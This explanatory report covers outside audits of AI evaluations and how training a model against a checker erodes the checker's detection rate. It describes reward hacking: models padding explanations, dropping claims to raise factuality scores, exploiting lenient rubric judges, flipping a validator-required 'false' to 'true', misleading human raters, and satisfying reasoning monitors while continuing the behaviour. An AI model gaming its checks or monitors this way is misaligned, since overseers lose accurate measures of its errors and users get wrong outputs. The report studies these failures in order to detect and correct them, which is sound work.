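Selective reporting can mislead even when every published score is genuine. If a product reads 80% of invoices correctly, its score on a random sample of 200 will usually be within about 3 points of 80%. The highest score from ten such samples will average about 84.4%. An outsider with no stake in the figure has less reason to report only the highest score.

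### How common are outside checks?

Developers rarely publish outside evaluations of their models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only 8 included any third-party evaluation, and a mention was enough to qualify. The Mistral 7B report, for example, counted because it said that "independent human evaluation was conducted". In a separate count, developers reran the competing models under one setup for 8 of the reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports for 22.

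Two language models did the coding for Türkoğlu, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation they gave was in the report, but it could not check whether the quotation supported the conclusion, and no person has checked the coding. The first two models agreed fairly well on third-party evaluation, with a kappa of at least 0.73.

Public descriptions of AI agents are even vaguer about who checks the work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied 63 such descriptions: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation. The validator was clearly independent in 4, partly independent in 36, and absent in 2. Another 20 were too unclear to judge, and the question didn't apply to the remaining one.

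A checker counted as clearly independent only if it was separate from the component that acted or used substantially different evidence. Running the same model again wasn't enough by itself. This criterion is mostly about the execution path, so even the four that met it may have had no outside author or evaluator. Having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee independence, because the reviewer may see only the agent's own summary.

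One person did the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that described their systems in detail. Companies may also have checks that they don't describe. The 4 in 63 therefore reflects only what is publicly described, and the actual share of agents with independent validators could be higher or lower.

### When two parties report different scores

Comparing a developer's score with an outsider's on the same test should show how much developers overstate their own models' performance, but few such pairs exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported any results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups, and in 94 of those groups (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%.

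The count includes gaps in either direction and makes no allowance for chance, so it doesn't show that developers exaggerate half the time. If a model's true accuracy is 70% and two honest organisations each test it on their own random sample of 200 questions, there is a more than one-in-four chance that their scores will differ by more than five percentage points.

Differences in setup can produce much larger gaps. In Luv Verma's first test of Qwen3-8B, an output limit that was too low reduced the model's score by about 65 points. That setting is missing for 95.6% of the scores that Reuel and colleagues examined. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is missing for 93.9%.

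Outsiders document their tests somewhat better. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider reported, developers documented 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders documented 16.6%. Without the settings, nobody can work out how much of a gap between their scores comes from the setup and how much from bias.

An older case shows how hard the two are to separate. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

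OpenAI's test and Epoch's may have differed in at least three ways. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used more computation or a more powerful setup, and noted that its own test used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI's may have used 180. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's.

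The 15-point gap is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty. It does show how the choice of headline figure can affect a reported result, since OpenAI had two figures and led with the higher one. Epoch wasn't a complete outsider, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only after the o3 announcement.

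### A sepsis alarm in a hospital

Medicine has better evidence, because hospitals find out which patients fell ill. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model is also a checker, but it checks patients instead of AI outputs.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and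 raised a false alarm on 17% of the other stays. The difference between these two rates, J, is 0.16.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Moving the alert threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't change the AUC.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again used Michigan patients, and their results suggest that measured accuracy depends heavily on which scores a tester counts. The AUC was about 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also left out scores from after doctors recognised the illness. Late scores are easier to get right because the records already show what the doctors suspect.

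A developer could count scores produced after doctors had already noticed the problem, report a high figure in good faith, and sell an alarm that gives little early warning. If something like this happened at Epic, the hospital's researchers corrected a misunderstanding of the task more than a biased report. They knew an alarm is useful only if it comes before doctors notice the problem.

Scores also tend to fall on new data, whoever does the testing. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared internal and external results for 86 programs that read medical images. They found that 81% of the programs did worse on the external data, and 24% scored at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

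These results suggest that a validator for AI outputs, if a company tunes it on its own customers' documents, will probably detect a smaller share of errors in somebody else's. The drop may differ in size, because hospitals vary in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, while two companies' invoices may look much alike.

### Who pays the auditor

In the sepsis and FrontierMath cases, the outsiders changed the data or the setup as well as the incentives. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes closer to testing incentives alone. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. For two years, the researchers instead randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories and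 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did, so they caught at most 12% of the violators. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

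The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Auditing firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more skilful auditors.

The old auditors were outsiders by most definitions. They worked for separate companies and took their own measurements, but still passed nearly nine in ten violators. The trial can't show how much of the change came from the new fee, because the researchers introduced it along with random assignment and repeat measurements. Perhaps the auditors would have behaved as well for their old clients if they had known somebody might repeat their measurements the next day.

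Most AI evaluators also work under contract to the companies they evaluate. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful what they say if they want the companies to invite them back. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, much as in Gujarat, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

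The Gujarat result gives good reason to try this, but the effect may differ in size for AI evaluations, which are harder to repeat. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team needs the same model version, the same settings and trustworthy reference answers, and the public record seldom includes even the settings. A pool would also have to give evaluators access to the models, because companies could still refuse access even if they no longer controlled payment.

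### What developers do better

A developer can check its model's outputs in ways an outsider would struggle to match. It can see the prompts, logs and intermediate steps, so it can trace a wrong figure to the source document, the model or the surrounding code. It can check every output before a customer sees it, while an outside audit usually covers a sample, often months later. It also knows which settings the model needs, whereas an outsider who sets the output limit too low will report errors that customers would never see.

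Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking AI companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff. The letter also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control over what they publish.

Outsiders also make mistakes. Researchers with no stake in any particular system built the BIRD database benchmark, but correcting a sample of its faulty examples changed which system ranked first. A developer that had complained about its ranking would have been right, but few people would have believed it because it had a stake in the result.

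Outside evaluators may also have a conflict of interest when they take money from the companies they evaluate or sell them other services, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

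For most business uses, it makes sense for the developer to run the validator on every output and for someone else to measure how well it works. They should choose the sample and establish the right answers without the developer's help. The customer is often well placed to do this. A company that buys an invoice reader pays for its errors and already has the invoices, just as the Michigan hospital had the patients' records.

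### What the new rules require of auditors

Several American governments now require or encourage outside audits of AI developers. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's laws, argued that the industry can't "grade its own homework". The rules mainly cover safety controls, such as monitoring that should stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, rather than the factual accuracy of ordinary outputs. But safety monitors are also checkers and can fail in the same ways.

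| Rule | Who needs an audit | What the auditor assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million, every year from 2028 | Substantial compliance with the law, and internal controls |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
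| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" |

The newest deadlines fall under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that the companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

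The Accord's wording, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires more than proof that a control exists. To decide whether monitoring is "operating as intended," an auditor must at least see it run. Whether the auditor must also measure how many problems it catches depends on what "intended" means. The blank-screen detectors in the study of 13 validators ran as designed but caught none of 90 blank screens, so whether they pass could depend on whether the auditor judges them by their design or their purpose.

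The Accord is voluntary and leaves that choice open. It neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies are to develop standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

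Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. According to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts, and developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of each report. Auditors assessing internal controls could test them on known violations, or they could only read policies and interview staff.

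TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Requiring a measured detection rate would answer part of that objection, because two auditors who plant the same violations can compare how many were detected.

California has put more effort into defining who counts as independent. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months. Their reports must cover results, supporting documentation and the audit's limitations, but the listed contents do not include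 error rates. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Legal requirements may also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent audits that are only for show. In Gujarat the law already required an audit, but the reports became truthful only after the researchers changed how auditors got their clients and pay. Under the Accord and the Illinois law, the company still hires its own auditor.

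## What happens to a checker's detection rate when outputs are optimised to pass it?

A checker's detection rate can collapse without any change to the checker. Suppose a developer runs a fixed checker on 100 outputs, trains the model to pass it more often, and then runs the same checker on 100 new outputs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong and caught | 32 | 5 |
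| Wrong and missed | 8 | 40 |
| Pass rate | 68% | 95% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 11% |

The training has raised the pass rate but made the model less accurate, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong has risen from 12% to 42%.

A checker's detection rate can fall when a model is trained to pass it, because the rate depends on the mix of errors and training changes that mix. For example, a schema check catches a missing invoice date but not a wrong date in a valid format. If the model learns to guess dates it can't read instead of leaving them out, the check will miss more of its errors.

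An audit from before the training would now lead to a large underestimate of the error rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates that rate from the share of outputs that a checker flags. It would divide 5% by the old detection rate of 0.8 and give about 6%, but the true error rate is 45%.

A measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, a general pattern known as *Goodhart's law*. In machine learning, *reward hacking* occurs when a model's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

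### Retrying, choosing and training

The mildest way to optimise against a checker is to retry until an output passes. With the untrained model above, 60 of every 68 accepted outputs are correct. If all inputs are equally hard and each attempt is independent, retrying therefore raises the share of delivered outputs that are correct from 60% on first attempts to 88%. However, a pass can no longer distinguish correct delivered outputs from incorrect ones, because all of them have passed.

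Inputs are rarely equally hard, though. Suppose that half are easy, and that 95% of attempts at them are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the check, and 4% are wrong and caught. For the hard half, the figures are 25%, 15% and 60%. The averages are the same as before, and a developer who discards every rejected output still gets 88% accuracy. But if the developer retries until every input has an accepted output, hard inputs make up a larger share of the accepted outputs, and accuracy drops to 81%.

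*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested a retry loop on medical records. Three small open models each turned 320 clinical scenarios into coded records. A validator listed any errors, and the model had up to three chances to fix them. The share of records that fit the schema rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Many of these repairs were probably harmless, such as replacing "BD" with "BID", both of which mean twice a day. Shen didn't check whether the diagnoses and treatments were right.

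One rule in that schema could lead a model to replace a correct answer with a false one. Each record has flags for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening, and the only permitted value is "true". If a model writes "false", the validator reports an invalid value and the loop sends the record back for correction. The model can then pass the check by changing the word to "true", whether or not anyone has checked for allergies.

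Choosing the best of many outputs applies more optimisation pressure, at least when the checker gives a graded score. Suppose one output in 20 has an error that earns it a higher score than any correct output. A developer who generates a single output gets such an error 5% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raises that to 56%, and keeping the highest-scoring of 64 raises it to 96%.

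Training can go further, because it changes which outputs the model produces. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for a prompt, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An error that the original model made once in a million attempts would almost never appear among 64 samples, but training can make it common if each small step towards it raises the score slightly.

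Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgment and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. Then they optimised a language model's outputs against a proxy and watched the gold score. It typically rose at first, flattened and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For choosing the best of many, the gain in gold score followed the curve

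$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the curve had $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. The constants depended on the proxy, and larger proxies did better.

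### An experiment where the true score is known

The gold model only approximated the true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task for which a computer can calculate that score exactly. The task involves access rules, such as whether an AI agent may send a file to an outside address. A model had to explain why the rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that settled the decision. Each request has ten features and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the outcome.

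The true score combines precision (the share of named features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation names), and deducts points for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features are enough to decide a case and the model names eight, including those three, recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%, which together give a score of about 0.55.

The researchers then damaged the checker in seven ways. Before any training, they measured each version's *selection error*, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher. Ties count as half an error, so scoring at random gives a selection error of 0.5. They trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731.

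| What the checker did | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Confused similar features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Lacked one of the rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Used a language model to find the named features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Misread 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misread 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
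| Misread 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Ignored precision and scored only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Asked only whether the named features were enough | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Looked only at the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(Two figures are from two training runs. The language-model judge's selection error comes from a separate set of cases.)

One checker tested whether the features named in an explanation were enough. An explanation that names every feature always passes this test, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Optimising against the recall-only checker led to the same padding, and that checker gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

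Several flawed checkers did no clear harm. A checker that lacks a rule often gives the wrong score, but it usually still ranks the better explanation higher, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking. A checker that looked only at the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, yet the true score hardly moved. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so there was nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

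Selection error therefore predicted harm only when combined with how often the checker's scores differed at all and whether the checker was too generous or too harsh. For the same selection error and number of useful steps, generous checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. A generous checker may reward a flaw that the model can easily learn, whereas a harsh one rejects some good outputs.

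The size of the damage, measured as the shortfall from a model trained on the exact score, did not replicate. For the "enough features" checker, it averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in ten further runs with different software and two base models. It was positive in all ten, and clearly so in seven. The team tested several possible causes of the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. So a developer could use selection error to spot a dangerous checker before training, but not to predict how much damage it would do. All this evidence comes from small models and one narrow kind of explanation.

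Training a model against a checker tests the checker differently from an ordinary audit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 checkers for robot behaviour, lists three ways researchers validate a checker: its agreement with human labels, the performance of the models they train with it, and its behaviour under reward hacking. A checker can agree with human labels and still do badly on the other two tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for reward hacking, in which researchers plant known biases in a checker and see which ones a model learns to exploit during training.

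### When accepted errors take over

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain mathematically why some of these runs went badly and others didn't. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker supplies the reward.) They assume that the checker stays fixed and accepts every correct output. If $p$ is the share of outputs it accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, accuracy is $p(1-q)$, which falls from 0.60 to 0.55 in the opening example.

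Training pushes $p$ up. Accuracy falls at any moment when

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as errors make up more of what passes, and the right side is the accuracy gained because more outputs pass.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the different kinds of output are connected inside the model. Take three groups: correct outputs ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected outputs ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes the group more likely fastest. Then $q$ grows if and only if

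$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative because accepted errors also earn reward, and the more common they are, the more they influence training. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs.

The simplest case is a model that picks one of three fixed answers, one from each group, and has a separate adjustable parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so accepted errors grow as a share of what passes only if they already make up more than half of it. In the opening example they make up 12%, so training would push that share towards zero.

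A language model's outputs share parameters, so errors can spread from a smaller starting proportion than if each output were learned separately. For example, teaching a model to name the features that settle a decision may also teach it to name features that don't. In a simulation with shared parameters by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when errors started at 10% of the outputs that passed. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

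Training logs alone are not enough to detect the takeover. They contain prompts, outputs, verdicts and the model's parameters, all of which would be the same if every accepted output were correct, because correctness affects training only through the verdicts. An alarm that uses only the logs must therefore go off equally often with or without accepted errors, so its J is zero. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment that uses only the logs can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs.

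A person who reads the logs and notices a false statement is adding outside knowledge. That is an audit, and Moya and colleagues show how to use audits during training:

1. The checker accepts some of the model's outputs, and an auditor labels a sample of them as correct or wrong.
2. The software computes the change in parameters that would make the audited errors less likely.
3. It removes the part of that change that would affect how fast the overall pass rate rises.
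4. It adds what is left to the ordinary training update.

The third step protects the correct outputs. If the correction reduces accepted errors without changing the pass rate, more correct outputs must pass. This assumes that the checker raises no false alarms and that the audited errors resemble the unaudited ones closely enough for the correction to work on both.

To test the idea, they trained a very small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an easy way to pass. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of outputs but only 2.2% were correct, so its detection rate was about 0.6%. With the correction, 97.2% of outputs were correct when the auditor labelled every accepted output, and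 95.2% when it labelled a quarter of them.

The hint made cheating unusually easy, and a program supplied perfect labels, whereas human audits would be slower and contain mistakes. Still, the result suggests that a developer may not need to audit everything if the errors are all of one kind, as they were here.

### Training on factuality scores

A common checker for longer factual answers splits each answer into claims, searches the web for each claim and calculates the share that the results support, called the answer's precision. A model can raise its precision by learning to state things correctly, but also by saying less, since an answer with one true claim scores higher than one with 49 true claims and one false claim.

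In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with such a checker, VeriScore. In early experiments, the model also learned to change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

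They then compared several rewards, averaging the results over six sets of questions. The last column reports GPT-4o's judgements of whether each answer was better than the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
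| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In these runs, the model made more supported claims than before and half as many unsupported ones. By this measure its answers were more accurate, but with the first two rewards GPT-4o chose the untrained model's answers more often than the trained model's, partly because the new facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a relevance term to the reward fixed most of this problem.

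In an earlier stage of the project, the researchers generated ten answers to each question, kept the most precise one and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Some of that drop may come from the new style of reasoning that the training also introduced.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of this kind, including a version of Chen's, and none reproduced in full. On a common set of tests, the trained models showed no substantial gain over the untrained one. Some scores had risen because the models said less:

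- A model trained with a method called FLAME got 21.5% of the short questions it attempted right, up from 18.1%. But it attempted 149 questions out of 1,000 instead of 188, and gave 32 correct answers instead of 34.
- A model trained with FAITH often answered in a single word. On one set of longer questions, its precision was 10.1% if an answer without any claims counted as zero, and 78.1% if such answers were left out. The untrained model scored 61.8%.

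Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward in Chen's method gives credit for *filler*, claims that are true but don't address the question. After training, 36% of biographies contained filler. They call this reward hacking, but the evidence that training caused it is weak, because the other methods that produced long answers had filler in up to 46% of their biographies.

The reproduction used a tenth of the original training steps, and the team trained each method only once, so it does not refute Chen's results either. It does show how much a factuality score depends on what it leaves out. VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims it should have accepted. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed, 97% of its acceptances were correct, compared with only 65% of its rejections.

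### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

Medical and scientific answers often have no single correct text to compare with, so some developers have a language model judge them against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the total weight. They cover content such as a list of three symptoms, a particular statement or advice to see a doctor. The required content was often quite specific, but only 3.6% of the weight went to criteria that require the judge to confirm that the content is correct.

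They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, regularly re-marked the answers. Whenever the training judge credited a criterion it hadn't credited 25 training steps earlier, the researchers checked whether all three panel members rejected it.

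With the weak judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited criteria about two to four times as often as the strong one. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The two comparisons count errors slightly differently, but training seems to have widened the gap between the judges.

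The kinds of mistake barely changed. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only matched its general topic, and they credited answers with statements they didn't make. Training produced more answers that exploited these weaknesses.

Even the strong judge didn't keep the answers good. When the panel compared medical answers from before and after training without the rubric, its average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 changed as follows:

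| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The judge had applied the rubric fairly well, so most of the problem was in the rubric itself.

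Factual correctness ratings fell, but the trained model may have been no more likely to get any particular fact wrong. The panel's instructions tie that rating to the *number* of false claims, and the answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers met more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads the whole answer would still come across more errors.

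### Do people miss more errors too?

People are checkers too, and many developers train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder for people to spot. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the raters' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in one question-answering experiment, from 53% to 30% in another, and from 70% to 52% for programs.

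These figures may not be sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but how much this training lowers raters' detection rates in practice remains unclear.

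A model trained against a monitor of its reasoning or honesty may similarly learn to satisfy the monitor while continuing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

### Checkers that stay out of the training

A common remedy is to keep a second checker out of training and use it only for evaluation. This works if the second checker detects problems the first one misses, which using a different model doesn't always ensure. Chen and colleagues held out two checkers. One was the original VeriScore, which uses different models from the fast version used in training but applies the same method. It gave its highest precision score, 74.5%, to the model with the least relevant answers. The other, GPT-4o, compared whole answers and ranked that model last.

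The padded explanations of access rules would pass many second checkers too. When Arunkumar V and colleagues tried their trained models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad had a recall of 0.965, so a held-out checker based on recall would have passed it. It also had the highest combined score for recall and precision of any model tested there, and only precision on its own gave a hint of the problem.

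A held-out checker also stops being held out once a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the developer saves 20 versions during training and releases the one that scores best on the checker. This puts much weaker pressure on the checker than training against it would, but the winning score will still tend to be too high, so the released version needs a fresh test.

Stopping early limits the damage, if the developer knows when to stop. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, even though the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. Stopping at the peak would have avoided that 0.016 drop. Training with the stronger judge helped more in this case, raising the best score to 0.319.

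They also propose a stopping signal that doesn't need a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software then computes how likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. The gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric narrows while the model is still learning to do what the rubric asks. In four runs, this signal closely followed the panel's marks and peaked within 100 steps of them. This is consistent with the theory of accepted errors, which rules out a guarantee but not a signal that happens to work. However, all four runs used the same base model and similar rubrics, and a closed gap can't show whether the answers contain errors that the rubric doesn't mention.

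Developers also limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that this had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an output is correct, so it slows the spread of accepted errors and correct outputs alike.

Repeated audits supply that information, and a fairly small audit can reveal a large change. In the opening example, 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs would contain about 12 errors before training and about 42 afterwards, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The developer can therefore see that something is wrong long before estimating the new detection rate, which takes more work.

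The labels have to come from the current model's outputs, since an audit from before training describes errors the model may no longer make. If the developer also uses the labels in training, as in the correction by Moya and colleagues, they need a sample not used in training to measure the result.
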